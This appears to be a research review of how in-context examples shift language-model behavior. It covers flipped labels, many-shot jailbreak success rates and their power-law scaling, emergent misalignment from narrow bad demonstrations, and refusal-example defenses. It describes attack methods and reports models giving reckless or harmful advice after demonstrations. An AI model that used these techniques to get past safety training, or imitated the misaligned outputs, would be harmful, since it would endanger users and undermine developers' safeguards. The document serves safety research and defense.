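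Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the finding more directly. They measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the right label, for every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. Random labels nearly always lowered that probability if the model could do the task in the first place. For Llama-2-70B on a sentiment task, the average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, which means the typical probability of the right label fell by about 40% if the logarithms are natural. Accuracy often changed much less, so a study that measures only accuracy can miss the effect.

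To rule out that models were only recognizing familiar tasks, Kossen and colleagues built a new task from private messages that two of them had exchanged. The models had to identify who wrote each message. They could not have seen these messages in training, but all except one small Falcon model did better than chance after seeing examples. Models can therefore learn a new rule from a prompt, at least a simple one.

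When the labels were flipped, the models' accuracy on the flipped task rose above chance, but they remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels. This gap in certainty leveled off as examples were added, and on most tasks it remained when the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were enough examples. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples can't fully remove the effect of what a model learned in training.

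Kossen and colleagues present this as evidence against Lu and colleagues' claim that large models override their priors. Much of the disagreement is about what "override" means. Lu and colleagues asked whether the model's answers reverse, and by that standard text-davinci-002 succeeded. Kossen and colleagues asked whether the model becomes as sure of the reversed answers as it was of the originals, a much stricter test. The two groups also disagree about facts, because Kossen and colleagues found that small models do change their answers when labels are flipped.

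The order of the examples mattered too. Kossen and colleagues switched from correct to flipped labels partway through some prompts, and from flipped to correct in others. Once a prompt had included equal numbers of both, the models' predictions favoured whichever kind had come last.

### Smaller models and longer prompts

Later work also counts against a strict size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested several types of model, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, and reports that all of them learned flipped-label tasks from examples. The type of task still matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and swapped "yes" and "no". Models did very badly with examples alone and much better with fine-tuning,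 especially when the two were combined. The puzzle leaves more room for error because the model has to work out the route before it can reverse the answer.

The number of examples may matter more than either. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that large numbers of examples can override biases that a few cannot. For *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) adopted a flipped-label test from that work. The model had to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the three labels shuffled.

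They used it to check that their account held beyond personas, the subject of most of their experiments. In the persona experiments, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct examples of an assistant answering as a particular character, then asked whether it would say certain statements. Half the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model could not succeed by always agreeing. As the number of examples grew, its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly around a transition point, and then leveled off, all within 128 examples. A test with 8 or 16 examples may therefore stop before a model's answers change, and its result would look like a fixed limit.

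### An override rate that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, makes the boldest claim that examples can't override what a model learned in training. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples per prompt. When the examples had flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed them in 51.6% of cases on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, both sets of film reviews. Yet the "semantic override rate" was zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar takes this as decisive evidence that small models can't redefine what labels mean.

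The rate is zero because of how he defines it. A prediction counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the label that the flipped examples call for:

override rate = P(prediction = true label and prediction = flipped label)

In a two-label task, the correct label and the flipped label are always different. If a review is positive, its flipped label is negative, so no single answer can match both. The same is true of the tasks with three and four labels, because flipping moved each label to the next one in a cycle. Every model would therefore score zero on this measure, whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them completely.

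Krishna Kumar also describes the rate in words, as the share of predictions that are correct under the flipped rule. Under that description, the rate on IMDB would be 51.6%. He calls the models' outputs incoherent because they satisfy neither the examples nor the prior, but in a two-label task each recognized answer matches either the true label or the flipped one. On IMDB, 48.4% of the answers matched the true label and the other 51.6% matched the flipped one.

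The accuracy figures are informative without the override rate. These are some of the results on the two sets of reviews:

| Model and task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base, SST-2 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SST-2 | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, SST-2 | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, SST-2 | 89.6% | 93.1% | 63.0% |
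| Llama-3.1-8B base, IMDB | 77.2% | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 93.4% | 76.0% | 37.0% |

The base Llama model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 37.4%, so it followed the flipped examples on 62.6% of the reviews. It had scored 66.4% with four flipped examples, so its accuracy was still falling fast when the test ended. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy hardly changed. Some models also fell below 50% on hate speech, but several of those had scored below 50% with no examples, so the flipped labels partly matched the answers they already tended to give.

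These figures fit Lu and colleagues' account of instruction tuning. With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the flipped labels more than the Instruct version on four of the five two-label tasks. The figures fit the account of model size less well, since a model with 8 billion weights partly reversed its answers while one with 12 billion did not. Krishna Kumar's prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the text, which also favored using the labels in the ordinary way. His data support the narrower conclusion that eight flipped examples rarely make a small model reverse its answers reliably.

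### From labels to refusals

A harmful demonstration resembles a flipped label because both show a response the model would not normally give. The label studies make it plausible that harmful demonstrations can shift a model's behavior, that the shift may stay small until there are enough examples, and that it will appear in the model's probabilities before it changes the answers. They also suggest that the strength of the model's prior matters and that training can alter that strength.

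Refusals could be harder to override than labels, however, because models learn them differently. Labels are arbitrary. People could agree to call good reviews "negative", and a model loses nothing by following that usage for one prompt. It learned the usual meaning from ordinary text, and nobody had to train it to resist users who wanted another. Developers train refusals to withstand pressure, using requests from people who want an answer and often deliberate attempts to get one. Instruction tuning also made labels harder to override, but it wasn't safety training, so it is only weak evidence about refusals. Kossen and colleagues did not test any models trained with RLHF.

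The personas that Bigelow and colleagues tested are a closer match. Two of them involved nihilistic views, which the researchers describe as the kind of behavior that training such as RLHF suppresses. Enough examples still produced nihilistic answers. But these answers were single words, and saying "yes" to a bleak statement is very different from giving someone dangerous instructions.

In other respects, a refusal may be easier to override than the usual meaning of a label. A model that complies with a harmful request is only helping, as it does with nearly every other request. Following flipped labels requires it to judge a review's sentiment correctly and then give the opposite answer, which it has rarely had to do.

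The standard of success also differs between label tests and refusals. Lu and colleagues count a prior as overridden only when accuracy falls below 50%, so the GPT-3 models that dropped to chance don't qualify. But a developer would hardly say that an aligned model's training had held if the model answered half of all harmful requests. Even a few percent could matter, depending on the request. A partial shift in a label test is therefore poor evidence that refusals will hold.

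Protective demonstrations are like correctly labeled examples, because both agree with what the model learned in training. In Krishna Kumar's tests, eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.5% to 79.3%. The model gained 37.8 points on a task where it had started at 40.6%, but only about two on SST-2, where it was already above 90%. If refusals work similarly, protective demonstrations will help most with requests that a model doesn't yet refuse reliably. Kossen and colleagues are doubtful about relying on a prompt for alignment, because the prompt may not change what the model learned in training and a user's later text could easily override the prompt.

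## How much do harmful examples weaken a model's refusals?

In tests on models from 2023, ten to twenty harmful demonstrations were enough to make aligned models answer roughly half or more of harmful requests. Eight demonstrations hardly affected Anthropic's Claude 2.0, also from 2023, but a couple of hundred made it comply. Some later models appear to be much less vulnerable, though the evidence on them is limited.

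### Up to twenty examples

Wei and colleagues tested their in-context attack with 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 harmful demonstrations before each request and averaged the results over three separately drawn sets of demonstrations. The three open models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens, so their tests stopped at 15 demonstrations, or at 10 for Llama-2, whose system message is long. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, then on HarmBench.

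| Examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% / 24% | 0% / 19% | 1% / 10% | 0% / 11% |
| 5 | 45% / 59% | 12% / 38% | 43% / 43% | 1% / 12% |
| 10 | 87% / 60% | 58% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 46% / 32% |
| 15 | 89% / 62% | – | 55% / 53% | 79% / 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% / 65% |

On AdvBench, the attack success rate against GPT-4 was still 1% with five harmful examples but reached 46% with ten and 81% with twenty, so a test that stopped at five would have missed the effect. Rates for the smaller models rose with fewer examples and then leveled off. Vicuna's rate rose only two points on AdvBench between 10 and 15 examples, and it stayed at around 60% on HarmBench from five examples onward. The HarmBench plateau may reflect limited ability as much as refusal, because a small model may be unable to reproduce the copyrighted text that some HarmBench prompts require.

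Measured from GPT-4's rates with no examples, twenty examples added 54 points on HarmBench and 81 on AdvBench. The demonstrations themselves came from AdvBench, which may have made them a closer match for the AdvBench requests. (How far examples on one subject affect requests on another is a separate question.)

Wei and colleagues also tested a few more models on HarmBench, using as many examples as would fit. The attack succeeded 65% of the time on Vicuna-13B, 69% on a version of Mistral-7B and 77% on the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Across five open models, a handful of examples succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, about as often as the strongest of the six other attacks in the comparison (58.8%), which needed access to the model's weights and a lot of computation.

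### Hundreds of examples

The amount of text a model could read at once grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which made room for many-shot attacks. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 2.0 with up to 205 harmful demonstrations, nearly 70,000 tokens of prompt, before a harmful request from one of four categories. Claude 2.0 also judged the responses after being shown about a dozen labeled cases, and it agreed with people on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

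| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% is probably a single response. The rates with up to eight examples were therefore indistinguishable from noise. With more examples, the rates rose in every category, and three of the four were still climbing quickly when the test ended. The model resisted violent and hateful requests best.

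The attack needed far fewer examples when the behavior was less harmful. In another test, the requests were harmless and the demonstrations showed the assistant insulting the user. About eight examples made Claude 2.0 reply with insults more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. Anil and colleagues summarize their results on Claude 2.0 as no effect with 5 examples and a consistent effect with 256. That summary fits the results for harmful requests, but the insults must have started with fewer examples.

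They also asked five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B) yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy. With enough examples, around 128 for most models, all five gave the undesirable answer nearly every time. The weakness therefore wasn't specific to one developer's training, although a one-word answer is much less serious than dangerous instructions.

A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 HarmBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 31% of the time. The best of the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on this model succeeded 2% of the time. The 31% is not directly comparable with the 65% that Wei and colleagues recorded for GPT-4, because the judges differed and the Claude test left out copyright requests and requests that depend on context.

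### The power law

Anil and colleagues also tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful responses. They added it up over all the tokens in a response instead of averaging it per token. On all three kinds of test, it fell as the number of examples n grew, in line with a power law:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

The values of C, α and K depend on the model and the task. If K is zero, a plot of this law with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line. C sets the line's height, or intercept, which shows how improbable the harmful response is at the outset. The exponent α sets how steeply the line falls, which shows how fast the model learns from further examples. K is a floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt gets longer.

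The intercept describes a prompt with one example, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Anil and colleagues use it to measure the model's behavior with no examples, but the formula gives an infinite NLL in that case. They also fitted a variant that stays finite at zero and found that it described small numbers of examples better.

An invented case shows what each number does. Suppose the harmful response is a single token, the word "yes" in answer to a question about whether it is fine to manipulate people. Its probability is then e^(−NLL). The first model below has C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and each of the others differs from it in one respect. (In the last one, C is lowered to 2 so that it starts from the same probability as the first.)

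| Examples | First model | Higher intercept (C = 8) | Lower exponent (α = 0.25) | Higher floor (C = 2, K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| 64 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 24.3% | 10.5% |
| 256 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 11.9% |
| Needed for 50% | 34 | 134 | about 1,100 | never |

In the first model, the NLL halves with every fourfold increase in examples, from 4 to 2 to 1. Doubling C makes the model look almost perfectly safe when it has seen one example, but an attacker needs only four times as many examples to get the same result as before. Halving α is much more effective, because the attacker then needs the square of the original number. With a floor of 2, the probability can never exceed 13.5%. A developer would therefore rather change the exponent α or the floor than the intercept C. Whether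 training can do this is a separate question.

The column for C = 8 also shows how a smooth law can look like a threshold. The probability is negligible with one example and still under 2% with four, then climbs quickly, although the NLL falls at the same steady rate throughout. GPT-4's sudden change between five and ten examples may have the same explanation, but this is a guess because Wei and colleagues reported only success rates.

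With such a law, a developer could measure the NLL with a few dozen examples and estimate how many an attacker would need, without producing a harmful response. The estimate is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range, which it may not. In the personality tests, the curves became straight only after a certain number of examples, so a fit to the earliest points would have misjudged the slope.

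Other formulas fit about as well as the power law. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared it with a Bayesian formula that treats each example as evidence about which task the model is facing. They trained small models on artificial data and fitted both formulas to the results. When they used all the data, the average errors were almost the same, at 2.7% for the power law and 2.8% for the Bayesian formula. When they used only the first 5% of each curve to predict the rest, the power law's error was 6.2% and the Bayesian formula's was 4.9%. Results from small models and artificial data can't settle which formula is right for a commercial chatbot, but they show that a good fit to short prompts leaves the behavior at long ones uncertain.

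### The same law on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues ran the same measurement on six harmless tests of logic, common sense and factual knowledge, using the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the correct answers more probable, and the increase followed a power law, as it did for harmful responses. The values of C and α can differ from task to task, but the curve had the same form.

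They take this as evidence that many-shot attacks use the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. They also show that a power law arises in a very simple mathematical model, where one component averages the information from all the examples and passes the result on. An average over n examples gets less noisy as n grows, and the effect of the remaining noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This doesn't fully account for what they observed, because the simple model always gives an exponent of 1 for the success rate, while the exponents measured in real models varied with model size.

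A shared curve is weak evidence of a shared cause, since many unrelated processes follow power laws. A more direct argument is that a many-shot prompt contains only examples and a request, so if the model's answer changes as examples are added, it has learned something from them, which is what in-context learning means. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the same internal parts to learn from harmful examples as from harmless ones. If it does, a developer can't simply remove the vulnerability to harmful examples and leave in-context learning intact.

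The ability to learn from examples in a prompt is very useful. An insurance company might give a model a hundred past claims, each sorted into the company's own categories, and ask it to sort the next one. The model should follow those examples even where they differ from its default behavior. Harmful demonstrations exploit the same tendency to follow examples. A model whose exponent was zero on every task would be immune to many-shot attacks, but it also couldn't learn the company's categories from examples. A developer needs the exponent to be low for harmful behavior and high for everything else, so the model has to distinguish harmful patterns from other patterns. Limiting prompt length would also stop the attack, but it would prevent users from giving the model long documents.

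### Larger models

If many-shot attacks depend on in-context learning, better learners should be easier to attack. Anil and colleagues tested this on models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. On the insult task, the larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful response, and their exponents were higher, so they learned faster as examples were added. This agrees with the flipped-label results of Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues.

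Larger models seem to learn faster from examples on some tasks but not on others. In an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights, the researchers measured performance on two harmless tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. The larger models gave better answers at every prompt length but did not learn faster from examples, and a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted both sets of results well. The same formula did not fit the results on the questions about psychopathy. The pattern on the insult task therefore may not extend to all harmful behavior.

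The models people use also differ in more than size. A developer's largest model may have had the most safety training, which can outweigh any greater skill at learning from examples. The newer results suggest that this happens.

### Newer models

The models discussed so far in this section date from around 2023, and the developers of later models have had time to respond. Anil and colleagues briefed many other developers on the attack and possible countermeasures after discovering how well it worked. They noted that the basic version required programming access and did not work through ChatGPT or Anthropic's chat site.

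The most useful recent figures come from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about a defense, but the researchers first attacked each model without one. They used Llama Guard 3, a model built to recognize unsafe content, to judge the responses.

| Model, no added defense | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 74.8% |
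| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% |

The small open models were still about as vulnerable as their 2023 predecessors, while the two commercial models answered only a tenth of the requests. In a further test with longer prompts, Chen and colleagues recorded rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. Both rates rose as the number of examples increased from 32, so the attack still had some effect on these models.

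It is unclear how many examples were used for the figures in the table. Chen and colleagues label them as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere they say Llama reached 63.5% with 64 examples and Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of examples increased from 32 to 256. The table may instead show each model's highest rate. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, there is no second figure to check against.

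A bigger problem is that there is no result for prompts without examples. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 11% of HarmBench requests with no attack, so the demonstrations might account for little or none of GPT-4o's 10.2% on the same benchmark. On AdvBench, where GPT-4 started from 0%, GPT-4o's 10.1% is more likely to be a real effect, unless Llama Guard 3 counts more responses as harmful than the judge used for GPT-4.

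An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how responses are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a model judged the responses. It is therefore risky to treat the drop from GPT-4's 65% on HarmBench to GPT-4o's 10.2% as a measure of progress. Some of the drop is probably real, though, because both figures come from model judges rather than phrase matching, and GPT-4o had at least as many examples in its prompt as GPT-4 did.

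A 10% success rate can mean that the same 10% of requests succeed on every attempt, or that every request succeeds on about one attempt in ten. In the second case, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each harmful request, the success rate was 50% even without an attack, according to their model judge. They tested open models, and commercial services can detect and block someone who keeps trying, but a test with one response per request may still understate the risk.

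A low success rate for many-shot attacks also doesn't mean a model resists other attacks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, harmful demonstrations succeeded against GPT-4o only 10.2% of the time, but two attacks that work gradually over several turns of conversation succeeded on 46.0% and 89.3% of HarmBench requests.

Evidence on the newest models is scarcer. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both images and text, including some from the Qwen3-VL family. They report that, across several models, the attack succeeded more often as the number of harmful demonstrations grew. A search of 2026 system cards, the capability and safety reports that developers publish with new models, found no success rates for many-shot attacks. Developers may well run such tests without publishing the results,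 or publish them elsewhere.

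## Do examples in one subject change behavior in others?

Bad examples on one subject can make some models behave badly on unrelated subjects, while other models show no such effect. The result depends heavily on how varied the examples are and whether the prompt presents them as behavior to imitate. There is far less evidence about good examples.

### Harmful demonstrations on another topic

Someone who wants dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in a prompt, so Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with demonstrations from different categories of harm than the final request. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from one other category. When they came from every category except the one being tested, the attack worked as well as with matching demonstrations in the most favorable case. In most categories the mismatch weakened the attack, but the success rate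 still rose with the number of demonstrations.

If the examples in a prompt show only one kind of harmful request being answered, the model can infer a narrow exception to its usual behavior. If they show many kinds being answered, the simplest explanation is that the assistant answers anything. But a varied set is also more likely to include an example that resembles the final request, and this experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance.

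### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad data in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak because the model can still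 refuse direct requests for harm.

How much fine-tuning changes behavior in other subjects seems to depend on both the variety of the training data and its resemblance to the test prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the model's internal representation of each test prompt with that of the training prompts, before fine-tuning. The further apart they were, the less the fine-tuning affected the answer.

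### The same effect from a prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that, without any training, bad examples from one narrow subject in a prompt can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

In such prompts, the bad answers appear as an assistant's replies, and the model has to write the next one. The effect could therefore come from reading harmful text or from continuing the behavior of the assistant in the examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented sets of eight reckless answers to questions about money or extreme sports, each set once as demonstrations and once as excerpts from documents for the model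 to consult. These are not harmful demonstrations in the strict sense, because the questions were ordinary ones that a model should answer and only the advice was bad.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, some about values and wishes and some about practical matters such as money and health. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses, and a response counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Each figure for the full set of questions is based on 640 responses, from ten separate sets of examples.

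| Subject of the examples and questions asked | Misaligned, as demonstrations | Misaligned, as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports, all 64 questions | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The 35 unrelated questions exclude anything close to money, physical risk, health, crime or a person in distress, yet the rates barely fell. All ten sets of examples produced a gap in both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 percentage points. But the effect varied by question, and more than a third of the unrelated questions showed no increase in misaligned answers.

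A further test included a question about feeling isolated after a move abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home after the demonstrations. When the prompt presented the demonstrations' advice in documents instead, Gemini suggested learning a few basic phrases and gradually getting to know people.

Human labels supported the judge's verdicts in this part of the study. People who didn't know how the examples had been presented labeled 320 of the responses. They counted 31.3% as misaligned for the finance demonstrations and none for the finance documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%.

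These results seem to contradict the test by Anil and colleagues, in which examples from one narrow category did not carry over to others. The two studies used different models and measured different things. Anil and colleagues asked models for help with serious harm, which developers specifically train them to refuse. Most of the questions in the newer study were harmless, so a model could give a reckless answer without overcoming that training. A prompt might therefore make a model's ordinary advice worse without weakening its refusals.

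The number of examples also had a different effect than in many-shot attacks, where more demonstrations make harmful responses more likely. In Liu and colleagues' finance test, about 40% of Gemini's scored responses were misaligned with two to eight examples, but only 7.8% were with 64, as refusals became more common. The test used only one set of examples, so the content of the later ones may explain part of the drop. If the pattern is general, the risk is greatest in the short prompts developers usually write, and a developer could cause the problem by accident with a few badly chosen examples.

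### Behavior to continue or evidence to consult

Unlike the demonstrations, the documents lacked the users' questions and the layout of a conversation. Liu and colleagues checked which differences mattered by presenting one set of finance answers to Gemini in other ways.

| How the prompt presented the same advice | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs, labeled as bad examples | 0% |
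| Question-and-answer pairs, labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A record of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same record, with a request to continue the behavior | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue the behavior | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout made almost no difference when the model had no reason to imitate the answers. Even a record of an assistant's behavior had little effect until the prompt included an instruction to continue that behavior.

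To test whether the request to continue was harmful by itself, the researchers replaced the reckless advice with sensible advice of the same length. The request then produced no misaligned responses to the unrelated questions, compared with 54.3% when the advice was reckless. Misaligned responses required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

A further test varied the apparent source of the bad advice. The same answers appeared either as the assistant's earlier messages or as the output of a tool, meaning an outside program that the model had called. Without a request to continue, no more than 4.8% of responses were misaligned in any condition. With one, the two models differed:

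| Model and subject | From the assistant | From a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Grok mostly did not follow the request when the advice came from a tool, whereas Gemini followed it whichever source the advice came from. The difference between sources for Grok is large, but it is based on only three sets of examples and fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The Gemini rates may be too low, because in a sample of 11 of its responses to these requests, a human rater labeled all 11 misaligned and the model judge labeled only two misaligned.

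The effect was absent in many models. After ordinary finance demonstrations, Grok gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%, although demonstrations of false beliefs raised Kimi's rate to 6.2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but their test used only 32 responses per condition and would miss a 6.2% rate about one time in eight. With up to 128 examples, several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap between demonstrations and documents, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

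The subject of the examples also mattered. Examples of bad medical advice in the prompt misaligned only 4.7% of Gemini's responses, although training on bad health advice is quite effective at causing misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on health advice even when only a quarter of it was incorrect.

Applications that retrieve documents routinely put other people's text into the prompt, so Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval from a collection in which half the documents were harmful. On questions about the same subjects as the documents, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe when the prompt presented the documents as evidence. The figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when the prompt included an instruction to follow the documents' behavior. On the broader questions, the finance documents led to misalignment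 in only 4.5% of scored responses even with that instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Developers can make the distinction explicit. A system message describing the material as untrusted evidence reduced the misalignment rate from 40–56% to zero in four conditions, each with 105 responses. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get around that message.

### What the difference implies about mechanism

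The documents contained harmful text but had almost no effect on the model's behavior, so the effect of such text depends on its role in the prompt. A control experiment from research on training had a similar result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* recounts that the discoverers of emergent misalignment also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

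Instruction-following explains part of the result. A model that follows a request to continue a pattern will do so whether the pattern is reckless or sensible, as Gemini did. But the ordinary demonstrations contained no such request, and the model still had to generalize from advice about margin loans to advice for someone who is lonely abroad.

Examples in one subject could change a model's behavior in others if the model infers a character from them. An assistant that gives reckless financial advice is probably reckless about other things too, and a model that imitates this assistant would carry the trait into new subjects. Wang and colleagues found evidence of something similar after training. Reasoning models they had rewarded for bad answers sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy", instead of ChatGPT. They also found a pattern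 of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern misaligned the original GPT-4o, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better.

A model may already have the character available before any bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that amplifying a similar pattern in a model with no such fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. A prompt might activate the same pattern, but direct evidence is lacking. Liu and colleagues found that a description of a reckless persona could replace the examples. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they also identified an internal direction that tracked the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Adjusting it did not reliably change the model's behavior, so they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

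### Do good examples spread as widely?

Developers would like a few demonstrations of honesty or care to improve a model's behavior in every subject, and good training data can have a similar effect. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that had no safety training. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 safe responses from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The resulting models did significantly better than the original on HarmBench, and also on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data.

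The training seems to have taught more than refusal, although refusing more often would also improve a model's HarmBench score. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the safe responses according to different ethical theories, and the models adopted the matching views. A model trained on consequentialist responses, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules regardless of the outcome.

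Fine-tuning on good data can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its responses were misaligned, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after similar repairs, models can behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave again when a prompt contains cues from the original bad training.

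The spread of good behavior isn't always desirable. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that training on well-behaved examples can cause misbehavior when a model applies the lesson in a situation where it doesn't fit. As a hypothetical example, a model that learns to keep medical records private might withhold them from the patient's own doctor.

All these results come from training. A search found no studies that put honest or careful demonstrations in an aligned model's prompt and then tested the model on unrelated tasks, though some may exist. The nearest evidence comes from base models. Llama-2-70B scored almost perfectly for safety with the URIAL prompt, which contained one harmless example but also written rules against harmful content.

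Liu and colleagues' control, which used sensible advice, can't settle the question either. Gemini gave no misaligned answers after reading that advice, but it gave almost none after reading the reckless documents without a request to continue, so there was hardly any room for improvement. A useful test would have to start with a fault that the model shows reliably without examples, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and then add demonstrations of good conduct in an unrelated subject.

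## How much protection do refusal examples give?

One or two refusal examples can stop nearly all attacks of one kind but very few of another. In tests on models from 2023, two examples cut the success rate of one attack on Vicuna-7B from 60% to 4%, but cut the rate of another only from 59% to 48%. Refusal examples protect less when the attacker tunes the attack with the examples already in the prompt, and they make some models refuse harmless requests.

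### Two examples against other attacks

To build their in-context defense, Wei and colleagues drew harmful requests at random from AdvBench, collected Vicuna's refusals, and placed one or two of these exchanges ahead of the user's message. They then attacked the models with methods that use no demonstrations. (They also tried harmful demonstrations, which largely overcame the refusals once there were five or more.)

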